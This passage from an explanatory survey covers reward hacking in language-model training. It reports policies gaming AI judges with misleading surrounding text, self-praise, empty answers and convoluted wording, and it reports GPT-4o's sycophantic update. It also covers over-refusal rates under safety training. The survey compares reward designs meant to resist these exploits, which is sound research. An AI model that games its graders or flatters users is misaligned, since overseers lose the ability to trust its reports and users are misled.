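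Policies trained under the judges that did not reason soon earned nearly the highest possible reward, while gpt-oss-120b's scores for them fell. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it, and rubrics didn't prevent it either. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the policy trained under that judge still exploited it. A reasoning judge less than a third of that size had lower agreement (85.9), yet gpt-oss-120b's scores for its policies kept rising. Agreement on ordinary answers was therefore a poor predictor of how well a judge would resist exploitation in training.

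The rising scores were misleading. The researchers read 100 outputs of one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that it had largely stopped doing what users asked. It surrounded its answers with text that misled the judge about what the task required and how good the answers were. Even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to warn about such text, gpt-oss-120b failed to detect it.

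The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used as a judge in training. GPT-4.1 graded the policy on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts, where the judge compares two answers instead of scoring one. On creative writing, it chose the policy's answers over those of the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time, which ranked the policy, a small model, above Gemini 2.5.

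The exploit did not work equally well everywhere. The same policy scored 39% on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, and policies that started from two other models did worse on the benchmark. The exploit may also have transferred partly because the judges were related. The training judges had learned gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and policies trained under judges that skipped this stage did not fool gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4.1 also comes from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show that the exploit would have worked on a judge from an unrelated developer.

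It does weaken any conclusion that rests only on a second language model's scores. If the researchers had not read the outputs, they would have reported a great success. The rise under gpt-oss-120b became steep only after 700 to 1,000 training steps, so the Berkeley policies, which trained for only 100, probably had not learned anything like it. Policies trained for longer against a pair of judges might learn it, and regrading with GLM-5.3-Flash would reveal it only if GLM did not also score it highly.

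*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compares judges from different model families, though in school mathematics rather than rubric grading. Wang trained small Qwen policies under judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer, and measured how much the policy raised the share of wrong solutions each judge accepted, on a scale from 0 (no increase) to 1 (the judge accepts all of them). With a half-billion-parameter policy, the score was 0.37 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.67 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge. Within a family, larger judges were harder to fool.

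A developer who combines judges from different families has to allow for these differences. A plain average of the Qwen and OLMo judges' verdicts would still reward a policy for fooling only the OLMo judge, whereas a gate would reward only solutions that both judges accept.

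## A reward model constrained by rules and AI judges: Meta's Mixture of Judges

A gate can also combine different kinds of sources. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example from Meta, called Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO). A reward model scores each answer, and a set of checks called a Mixture of Judges determines whether the answer keeps its score.

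The team wanted to fix two problems with ordinary reward-model training. First, reward models often give high scores to wrong answers. Second, developers who train for several goals usually add up the reward models' scores with fixed weights, and no set of weights suits every prompt. A mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may work for ordinary questions but produce risky answers to dangerous ones.

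### The judges

The team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on five tasks: general chat, following precise instructions, mathematics and code, engagement (writing replies that users will like), and handling harmful requests. One reward model scored helpfulness on the first three tasks, a second scored engagement, and a third scored safety. The judges covered weaknesses the team already knew about.

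| Judge | Kind | What it is there to catch | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Rule-based | Wrong final answers | Compares the final answer with an answer key |
| Code | Rule-based | Programs that don't work | Runs unit tests |
| Precise instructions | Rule-based | Ignored requests, such as "answer in two paragraphs" | Matches text against more than 30 types of instruction |
| False refusal | Language model | Refusals of harmless requests | An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, fine-tuned to recognize refusals |
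| Factuality | Language model | False claims | A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that sees the correct answer |
| Safety | Language model | Unsafe content | Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier |

The paper also lists a style judge but doesn't explain how it works.

The three AI judges all come from the Llama 3 family, as do the policy and the reward models for helpfulness and safety, so their blind spots probably overlap. The factuality judge relies less on its own knowledge, because its prompt contains the correct answer. Only the rule-based judges don't use a Llama model.

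The judges make mistakes too. The mathematics judge fails a correct answer if the policy doesn't state it in the required format. The team accepted this because it also teaches the policy to follow instructions.

### How an answer gets its reward

In each round of training, the policy writes one or more answers to each prompt. The reward model scores them, and every judge assigned to the task passes or fails them. An answer that fails one judge counts as a failure. (The paper's pseudocode joins the verdicts with a logical "or", which would let an answer through if it passed any one judge, but the text and the formulas require it to pass them all.)

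Raw reward-model scores are hard to compare across prompts because a reward model learns only to rank answers to the same prompt. In the paper's examples, two answers to a mathematics problem scored 4.75 and 4.59, and two answers to a coding problem scored 1.80 and 0.96. A training algorithm that favours above-average scores would make both mathematics answers more likely and both programs less likely, regardless of quality.

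CGPO therefore compares each answer with a baseline answer to the same prompt, which is either a good answer from the training data or one written by the starting model. The calibrated reward is

R(x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, b)),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, b the baseline answer, r the raw score, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, R is the estimated probability that people would prefer y to b. Because R can't exceed 1, a single answer with an extreme raw score can't dominate the update.

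Let pass(x, y) be 1 if the answer passes every judge and 0 if it doesn't. The policy is then trained to

maximize the average of R(x, y) · pass(x, y).

Constrained optimization often puts a price on each violation and adjusts the price during training. Multiplying by pass(x, y) avoids that, so the developer has no prices to tune. The team also multiplies the reward by

max(1 − log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))/KLmax, 0),

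where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and KLmax is a limit that the developer chooses. This factor is 1 for an answer that is as likely as it was at the start. It falls to 0 as the answer becomes much more likely than that. Finally, the update subtracts the batch's average reward, much as GRPO subtracts the group's.

The two mathematics answers show what the judge does. The problem was to simplify 9 · (12/7) · (−35/36), which is −15. The answer that scored 4.75 dropped the minus sign and gave 15, while the correct answer scored 4.59. Suppose the baseline answer scored 4.0 and the policy hasn't yet moved from its starting point. The calibrated rewards are then 0.68 for the wrong answer and 0.64 for the correct one. If these two answers were the whole batch, the average would be 0.66, and training would make the wrong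 answer slightly more likely and the correct one slightly less likely. The mathematics judge fails the wrong answer, so that answer's reward drops to 0. The average falls to 0.32, which puts the correct answer 0.32 above it and the wrong answer 0.32 below.

In the coding example, the task was to write a function that checks whether a number is a perfect cube. The reward model scored a hand-typed list of cubes, with several mistakes in it, above a short program that computed a root. The paper labels the short program as high quality, but the program takes the square root instead of the cube root, so it rejects 27. Both answers would fail unit tests, so the example is a good argument for running the code.

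The team proves that, under some assumptions, the share of failing answers shrinks toward zero during training. That guarantee covers only violations the judges detect. An answer whose violation they miss keeps its full reward-model score, including any points for length or tone.

Two other versions of CGPO treat failures differently. The ranking version discards failing answers, along with any that have drifted too far from the starting model. It then trains on the highest-scoring answer that remains, so the policy never learns directly from its failures. The pairwise version trains the policy to prefer the highest-scoring answer that passed over the lowest-scoring one that failed.

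### Sorting prompts by task

A mathematics judge isn't useful for a request for a poem, so CGPO sorts prompts into groups, either when developers collect them or by asking a language model to classify them. Each group has its own reward model, judges and training settings. The system computes an update for each group and adds the updates together with fixed weights.

The prompts also include the information the judges need. Mathematics problems come with answers, coding problems with unit tests, and instruction prompts with a list of the rules to check. Within general chat, the factuality judge runs only on two sets of questions with known answers.

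Sorting prompts into groups also lets the developer allow the policy to change more where the judges are reliable. For mathematics, code and precise instructions, the team let the policy move further from its starting point and sampled more answers per prompt. They kept it closer to the start for general chat, where no judge is precise. This is a sensible response to the risk of reward hacking, but a prompt sorted into the wrong group gets the wrong judges.

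### Gains over training without judges

The team first briefly trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a reward model. They then compared CGPO with two baselines. One continued the DPO training for much longer. The other used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with no judges and a single reward model trained on all the preference data. PPO and CGPO both ran for 600 steps.

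All figures in the table are percentages. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure chat quality, and AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 as the judge. IFEval tests how well models follow precise instructions, MATH and GSM8K test math, and HumanEval and MBPP test coding.

| Test | Starting model | PPO | CGPO, gradient version | CGPO, ranking version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 13.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 |
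| Arena-Hard | 18.8 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 |
| IFEval | 75 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| MATH | 44 | 46 | 48 | 47 |
| GSM8K | 88 | 91 | 93 | 92 |
| HumanEval, no examples in the prompt | 15 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 |
| MBPP, no examples | 51 | 0.2 | 63 | 57 |
| MBPP, four examples | 57 | 62 | 62 | 58 |
| Unsafe replies (lower is better) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| False refusals (lower is better) | 16 | 12 | 4 | 12 |

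The gains over PPO are only one or two points in mathematics but much larger in code without examples, where PPO's scores fell almost to zero. Xu and colleagues call this severe reward hacking. The PPO model still solved about two thirds of the problems when the prompt contained four examples, so it could evidently still program but had probably stopped presenting its code in a form that the tests could run. The starting model showed a milder version of the same weakness on HumanEval (15% without examples and 70% with them).

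The chat results are harder to attribute to the judges. The gradient and ranking versions used the same reward models and judges but differ by 17 points on AlpacaEval 2, far more than the gradient version's lead over PPO. The pairwise version scored only 18.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and did worse than the starting model on IFEval. The training algorithm therefore matters at least as much as the judges for chat results. The 7.4% gain over PPO on AlpacaEval 2 claimed in the abstract matches none of the versions in the paper's results.

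The gradient version refused far fewer harmless requests than PPO, but it gave more unsafe replies. The false-refusal test also resembles the training, because both rely on a refusal classifier and the test drew on a public set of prompts that the team had used in training.

### Taking the judges away

The comparison with PPO changes the reward models, their calibration, the training algorithm and the judges all at once. To isolate the effect of the judges, the team removed all of them from the gradient version, changed nothing else, and trained again for 600 steps.

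Without judges, scores for code without examples fell sharply after about 180 steps, as they had with PPO. Scores in mathematics and in code with four examples still rose, but by much less than with the judges. Calibration, separate reward models and the limit on drift were therefore not enough on their own to prevent reward hacking. This result is stronger evidence that the judges helped than the comparison with PPO is.

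However, the ablation covers only the mathematics and coding benchmarks, where the judges are rule-based. It therefore provides no evidence that the AI judges for factuality, refusals or safety contributed anything. Removing one judge at a time would have shown which ones mattered.

The design also can't separate the effect of combining different kinds of sources from the effect of adding supervision. The training set included nearly 120,000 mathematics and coding problems with answer keys or unit tests. The policy learns from those keys and tests only when the judges are used; otherwise it gets only the reward model's scores on the same problems. The run with judges could be better because rules and reward models make different mistakes, or simply because its training uses the correct answers.

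A fairer test would give the same information to a system with one kind of source. The team could have used the answer keys to build pairs of correct and incorrect answers, trained the reward model on those pairs, and dropped the judges. If the gate still did better than this system, the advantage would come from checking answers by rule rather than from the extra data. Another control would use a second reward model as the gate in place of the mathematics judge.

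The distinction may not matter much to a developer with answer keys, since a rule-based judge is an easy way to use them. It matters more for tasks without answer keys, such as general chat, where adding a different kind of source may bring in no reliable information and Meta's ablation is a poor guide to the result.

### Adding rules to the score: OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

A gate is a blunt tool for faults of degree, such as a refusal that is correct but preachy. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, described an OpenAI method that adds to the reward model's score instead. Despite the name, no fixed program checks the answers. A language model reads each answer and estimates the probability that each of a series of short statements, called *propositions*, is true of it. Examples are "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language".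 In the terms used here, this is an AI judge with very narrow questions. The total reward is

total = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N,

where r is the reward model's score, the φs are mostly the estimated probabilities, and the ws are weights. The number of terms ranges from 18 to 23, depending on whether the ideal response is to comply, refuse outright or refuse with care.

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights on synthetic answers. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four answers of known quality. If the policy should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the fitting procedure then tries to reduce the loss

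max(0, 1 + total(worse answer) − total(better answer)),

which is zero only if the better answer wins by at least one point.

Suppose the reward model scores an answer with forbidden content at 2.0 and a polite refusal at 0.5. The loss is 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. Giving the proposition "contains forbidden content" a weight of −2.5 lowers the bad answer's total to −0.5, and the loss becomes zero. But if the policy later produces a forbidden answer that the reward model scores at 4.0, its total is 1.5, higher than the refusal's 0.5, whereas a gate would give that answer no reward. The fitted weights are reliable only for answers like those in the synthetic data.

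The method needs little human labour. The team used 518 human-labelled answers to refine the grader's instructions. Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. But the grader has to be good, because the largest model judged propositions correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%.

The human-feedback baseline used the same safety prompts. Annotators with months of experience on similar work rated four answers to each prompt, and the team added these ratings to the reward model's training data. Researchers then graded the models' answers without knowing which model had written each one.

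| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human feedback | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. By this measure, human feedback did worse than no safety training, because the model trained this way refused about 15% of harmless requests. But F1 treats a needless refusal as equal to an unsafe answer, which few developers would accept for the most dangerous topics. Human feedback was the safest option here and on unsafe prompts from public chat logs, where 99.8% of its answers were safe by the team's own measure, compared with 96.0% for Rule-Based Rewards.

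The human baseline also had a flaw in its data that had little to do with human judgement. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with a badly rated refusal, so the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, and the first version of the baseline refused every harmless request in the test. The team added refusals by hand and trained again, and the 91.7 comes from this corrected version. Adding the propositions to the baseline's reward model reduced needless refusals by about 16 percentage points in a smaller policy.

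Mu and colleagues tested each part of the reward separately, which Meta's ablation did not do. The reward model alone led to more unsafe answers than the two parts together, and the propositions alone, with no reward-model score on safety prompts, led to slightly more needless refusals. This is modest evidence that the two sources correct each other's errors, although here too each has information the other lacks.

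### Multiplying two graded scores

OpenAI later moved to a reward that works more like a gate. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the company's safety training for GPT-5. One reward model scores helpfulness, h, and another scores compliance with the safety policy, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is h · s. A response with a severe violation has s = 0 and earns nothing, as in CGPO, but one with a borderline violation loses only part of its reward.

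Suppose a detailed answer about explosives has h = 0.9 and s = 0.2, and a general overview has h = 0.5 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0.18 and 0.50. With a pass/fail judge, the detailed answer would earn either nothing or the full 0.9, depending on the threshold. The helpfulness score also credits safe alternatives, so a policy that has to refuse can still earn reward by offering them.

In a controlled experiment, the team trained one version of a model with this method and another to refuse unsafe requests. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the first version's answers safe and 87% of the second's. They found the first version's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the second's 30%, with ties for the rest. The experiment also changed the training examples used before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

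### Mixed signals in developers' reports since 2025

Mixed rewards were common in developers' technical reports by 2026. *GLM-4.5* (2025), from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes combining fixed rules, a reward model trained on human preferences, and an AI critic. Its successor, *GLM-5* (2026), keeps this three-part structure. According to its developers, reward models that output a single score are consistent and efficient, while language models that write an evaluation are harder to hack but give more variable scores. *GLM-5* gives no weights or ablation for the mix, so the report is better evidence of what developers do than of how well the mix works.

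*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, assigns sources by task, much as CGPO does. Rules check logic, code and instructions. Language models verify answers in science and mathematics. A generative reward model compares open-ended answers with a fixed reference, and a judge with a rubric grades research reports. In a test over 450 training steps, the language-model verifier beat a rule-based mathematics checker by 2.0% on average. The test only compared replacing one source with the other, and a mixture might have done better than either.

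*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) separates tasks further by training an expert model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, with reward models suited to that domain. It then trains a single model to imitate all the experts. Because each reward acts only on its own expert, reinforcement learning doesn't need weights to balance the rewards from different domains.

Other developers still add scores together. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, weights an AI judge's rubric score and a rule-based check nine to one.

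*BaseReward* (2025), a paper on a reward model for text and images, compares three training rewards on tasks with known answers: an exact-match rule, the reward model, and a hybrid of the two. The hybrid gave the most consistent gains. Its reward is 1 if the answer matches the key and otherwise σ(r), the reward model's raw score r mapped to between 0 and 1 by a sigmoid. A wrong answer with a raw score of 3 therefore gets 0.95, almost as much as a correct one, whereas CGPO would give it nothing.

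*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends the opposite for code. If the rule-based check gives an answer zero, the AI judge's reward must also be zero, because partial credit from the judge teaches the policy to repeat fatal errors. The paper also advises developers to enforce structural requirements in the check instead of leaving them to the judge, and to track both the total reward and how often the policy breaks each requirement.

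The two recommendations probably suit different checks. An exact-match rule rejects many correct answers because they are phrased differently, and a reward model can give those answers some credit. Code with a fatal structural error is useless however well it reads, so partial credit can only do harm. Before choosing, a developer should read a sample of the answers the check rejects and count how many are good.

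## Exact checks beside AI judges

Meta's ablation shows that rule-based judges helped in mathematics and code, but it doesn't show whether rules and AI judges fail on different answers. Mathematics is well suited to testing this, because a program and a language model can both compare an answer with the same key.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) with only rule-based rewards, for correct final answers and the required format, both of which a program can check. DeepSeek wrote that it avoided a neural reward model because the policy may learn to hack it during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining it takes compute and complicates the pipeline. It still used reward models for general requests, whose answers a program can't check.

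### Right answers that programs reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable such programs are in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They collected 8,000 model-written answers to problems from four mathematics training sets and had GPT-4o label each answer right or wrong. On a sample of 1,000, its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators (kappa = 0.93).

When three popular rule-based checks accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But they recognized only 86% of right answers on average, as few as 78% on a harder set, and fewer than 60% on general science questions. For example, a check may reject "180 minutes" when the key is "3 hours". The checks also missed more right answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

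Huang and colleagues then gave language models only the answers that one of these checks had not accepted. About 17% of these answers were right, judging by the success rate of random guessing. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model recognized 49% of the right answers, and 68% of the answers it approved were right. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 59% and 79%. The check and the judges therefore make different mistakes, but the judges also missed roughly half of the right answers that the check missed.

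The program's mistakes are nearly all false rejections, so the team combined the program and the judge in the opposite way to Meta's gate. The program grades first, and only the answers it rejects go to the judge, so either one can accept an answer.

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right, and the program accepts 92% of the right ones and rejects the other 48. The smaller judge recovers 49% of those 48, about 24, but also accepts about 11 wrong answers. Together, the program and the judge accept 96% of the right answers, and about 2% of what they accept is wrong. The measured results were similar. The pair accepted about three percentage points more of the right answers than the program alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were right.

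The improvement carried over to training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 41.0% on six mathematics tests before training, 55.0% after training with the program alone, and 57.3% after training with both the program and the smaller judge. Adding the judge increased training time by about a quarter. In general science, where the program recognized only 47% of right answers, training with both led training with the program alone by 3.6 points.

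### Empty answers that judges accept

The team next fine-tuned the smaller judge to verify answers. On the fixed set, the share of right answers it recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its approvals that were right rose from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 training steps, the policy learned to get this judge to accept answers with no mathematical content. The training reward shot up, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell steeply and test accuracy collapsed. The run's best score before the collapse was 55.6%, barely above the program's 55.0%.

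The program correctly rejected the empty answers but gave no protection, because the pair then passed them to the judge. Under a rule that both must accept, this exploit would have earned no reward, but the rule would also have rejected every right answer that the program failed to recognize, which is the problem the judge was meant to solve. Using a judge to correct false rejections therefore also lets in answers that exploit the judge's loopholes.

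Accuracy on ordinary answers was again a poor predictor of how well a judge resisted trick answers. Huang and colleagues tested a range of judges on 13 kinds of trick answer. The judge most accurate on ordinary answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model called general-verifier, accepted 28.5% of one kind. xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter model that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted about 1% or less of each of the main kinds. When the team trained a policy with xVerify in the pair, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment.

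This seems to conflict with the Meta and Yale study of open-ended answers, in which policies quickly exploited the judges that did not reason. The task may explain the difference, because comparing a short answer with a key takes little reasoning, and any reasoning the judge writes gives a trick answer more text to influence.

### What a 10% weight can prevent

A developer can also average the two sources, as Alibaba's Qwen team did for *Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026). This model simulates a computer environment by reading what an AI agent has done so far and predicting what the terminal, website or app would return next.

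An AI judge marks each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The judge's score is the average mark times five, so it runs from 5 to 25. For a subset of the training data, a program also tests the prediction and scores it 0 or 25. The reward is then

reward = 0.9 × judge's score + 0.1 × check's score.

The policy learned to exploit the judge by praising its own work in the predicted output and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. The table compares how the formula treats an honest prediction and one that the judge rates highly but that fails the check.

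| Prediction | Judge's score | Check's score | Reward, 9:1 average | Reward if the check were a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks from the judge, fails the check | 25 | 0 | 22.5 | 0 |
| Four out of five on every mark, passes the check | 20 | 25 | 20.5 | 20 |

Under the average, the prediction that fails the check gets the higher reward. Passing the check adds 2.5 points of reward, but the policy can make up for failing it by raising the judge's score by 2.5/0.9 ≈ 2.8 points. One extra mark on each of three of the five criteria adds 3 points, which is enough.

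The same reasoning gives the weight that a check needs. Let w be its weight and g the number of points by which an exploit raises the judge's score. An honest prediction that passes beats the exploit if 25w is greater than (1 − w)g, which means that

w > g/(25 + g).

An exploit that adds one mark on every criterion has g = 5, so the check needs a weight above 17% to make it unprofitable. For an exploit that raises the score from 5 to 25, the weight must be above 44%. A 10% weight can decide between predictions with similar scores and make small exploits unprofitable, but not large ones. It also has no effect if the data has no check, or if every prediction in a group fails the check, since they all lose the same 2.5 points.

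The Qwen team says the check effectively reduces reward hacking, but the paper doesn't include a training run without it. The two alternatives the team tested were other ways of using a judge, and both learned more slowly. To defend against self-praise, the team also gave the judge stricter instructions for content that has only one correct form and removed everything but the predicted output before grading. Either of these changes could explain why self-praise stopped increasing the reward.

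A separate set of rule-based tests gives some indirect evidence about the larger version of the model. Its average on these tests was 67.1%, up from 60.0% for the model it started from, so training improved more than what a judge rewards. Simulated web search was an exception, where the judge's score rose from 30.8 to 37.8 out of 100 while accuracy on the rule-based tests fell from 63.5% to 59.0%. This doesn't prove reward hacking, because the two measure different things and the comparison covers all stages of training. But it is a reason to track the check's results separately, since a 9:1 average of the judge's and check's scores would rise despite the drop in accuracy.

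Tarek and Beheshti's *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (September 2025) also combines reward terms, in this case for medical questions with known answers. The policy had learned to answer without reasoning first, or to exploit the reward with an unusual reasoning format. The composite reward combines the reward for a correct answer with a penalty for each habit. Tarek and Beheshti report better-formatted reasoning, less reward hacking and good accuracy. The penalties target hacks the team already knew about, so a drop in those hacks is expected and provides little evidence about hacks nobody has listed.

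### Programs that a policy can exploit

Flattery can't sway a program that checks answers, but the program can test the wrong thing. For example, code may pass every available test and fail on inputs that the tests omit. Moya and colleagues show that if hacks (wrong answers that pass the check) grow quickly enough as a share of accepted answers, correct answers become rarer even as the reward rises. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% during training, while hacks grow from 10% to 30% of accepted answers. The reward rises by ten points, but correct answers fall from 45% of all answers (50% × 90%) to 42% (60% × 70%).

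Most experiments can't measure this directly, because nobody knows the true reward for each answer. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program can calculate that reward. The policy explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. Each case has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out exactly which features were enough to determine the decision.

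An explanation's true score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of necessary features that the explanation cites), minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against this score and against several flawed versions of it. The model's true score was 0.731 before training.

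| What the training reward measured | True score after training | Features cited, start to end of training |
|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0.838 | 5.3 to 3.9 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision | 0.667 | 6.0 to 7.5 |
| Recall without precision | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Only whether the decision is right | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| The true score, with an AI judge identifying the cited features | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

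Researchers often use the plausible check in the second row to evaluate explanations. But it doesn't penalize irrelevant features, so the policy learned to cite nearly everything. If an explanation cites eight features, including the only three that matter, its precision is 3/8, its recall is 1 and its true score is about 0.55 before penalties, yet it can get full marks on the check. On test cases, the check's score reached 0.940 as the true score fell to 0.667.

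The check in the fourth row failed in another way. The model already got nearly every decision right, so all answers in a group usually earned the same reward, and the policy had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

The run with an AI judge did about as well as the runs with the true score, which reached 0.838 and 0.905. This shows that what a source rewards can matter more than whether it is a program or a language model. The result is not evidence that judges are safer than programs, because the judge only had to pick out which features an explanation cited, a fixed formula did the rest, and the team ran this version once.

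Arunkumar and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before training by measuring how often each check preferred the worse of two prepared explanations, and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. Checks that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same rate of wrong preferences. In a second implementation, the ratio was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The check in the second row also did much less damage in that implementation, between 0.017 and 0.096 instead of 0.218, and five attempts to explain the difference failed. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

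That direction fits the mathematics results. Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers, which wastes some of the training signal. A judge or a badly chosen program that accepts wrong answers gives the policy something to exploit. A developer who has to choose therefore has a reason to prefer strict checks, but a very strict check leaves more groups of answers without any reward.

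### Which loophole a policy finds

Some loopholes do no harm during training. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge that worked well for Huang and colleagues accepted more than 20% of several kinds of trick answer, yet the policy never exploited it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge then accepts it. They call the expected number of such rewarded answers per training step the trick's *exposure*:

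exposure = answers per step × share of answers that use the trick × judge's acceptance rate.

With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and succeeds 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that appears in 0.5% and succeeds 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2, so the policy should learn the less reliable trick first.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with seven judges and 14 kinds of empty answer. Their policy almost never wrote such answers on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers), so before most runs they replaced about a quarter of its fine-tuning examples with them. The policy exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it started with the kind of empty answer that had the highest exposure. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of the 12. Testing the judge alone can therefore give the wrong prediction of which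 kind the policy will exploit first.

The policy exploited a judge only when the problems were hard for the policy. The training algorithm, GRPO, divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If a judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47. If it accepts six, each gets 0.54. An accepted trick therefore gets the largest advantage when honest answers rarely succeed. False rejections probably make this worse, because they reduce the number of other rewarded answers in the group.

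These experiments concern loopholes in AI judges, but the same reasoning should apply to programs. A program gives the same verdict every time, so its acceptance rate for any answer is either 0 or 1. The effect of a loophole in a program then depends mainly on how often the policy finds it, since exploiting it always works.

### Repairs that put a new question to the same judge

Developers who discover an exploit can add another kind of source, but sometimes they only need to ask the judge a different question. One example comes from *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a Meta benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks such as sending messages and booking cabs on a simulated smartphone. Its verifier compares every action that changes something on the phone with a list of required actions. A program checks exact details, such as which contact the agent chose, and an AI judge checks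 free text, such as the wording of a message. The verifier also checks the order and timing of actions, and the agent succeeds only if all the required actions match.

The exact checks help a great deal. On 450 agent runs that people had labelled, only 53% of the runs that an AI judge accepted on its own were successful, compared with 99% for the full verifier. The full verifier also recognized more of the successful runs (95% against 83%). The exact checks are not the only difference between the two, because the full verifier also breaks the task into small questions, while the judge alone assesses a whole run.

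Exact checks could not protect the free text, however. When the team trained an agent against the verifier, the agent learned to write convoluted text that confused the judge into accepting it. In response, the team had the same judge also assess the text's style.

AdvancedIF, a Meta benchmark for following complicated instructions (November 2025), came with a training method that needed a similar fix. An AI judge graded each answer against a rubric, and the policy learned to add text meant to impress the judge. The team added standard criteria to the rubrics to penalize such text, and the same judge applied them.

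In both cases the judge could recognize the trick once asked about it, so the original error was in the developers' questions. A second judge with the same questions might well have accepted the same tricks. But adding a question doesn't always work. The Meta and Yale team warned its judge about misleading text, and the judge still missed it.

Closing one loophole can also lead the policy to exploit another. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one of the planted tricks, as a developer might after discovering it. The policy switched to a different trick in all four runs. In three of them, exposure had predicted which trick it would be. Because this policy had several planted tricks available, an ordinary policy might take much longer to find a replacement.

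These repairs also depend on someone noticing the exploit, and Moya and colleagues showed that the training record cannot guarantee this. They propose checking some of the accepted answers for correctness by other means, then using the results to change the training step so that accepted errors become less likely and correct answers more likely. This works if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the push toward errors from the flawed check. In their experiments, which included a language model, checking only part of the answers was enough to reduce accepted errors and increase correct answers.

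## Human review: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

When no program can tell whether an answer is good, an independent check usually has to come from people. In April 2025, OpenAI had several kinds of human judgement on an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It released the update, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered and agreed with users too much.

OpenAI explained what had happened in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and on 2 May 2025 in a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that pursues approval by exploiting quirks in the people who judge its answers, without making the answers better. That amounts to reward hacking with human approval as the proxy. Besides flattering users, the updated GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

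### A signal from users' thumbs

OpenAI already trained GPT-4o with reward signals from mixed sources. After fine-tuning a model on good example answers, it runs reinforcement learning with signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. OpenAI hasn't published how much weight each signal gets.

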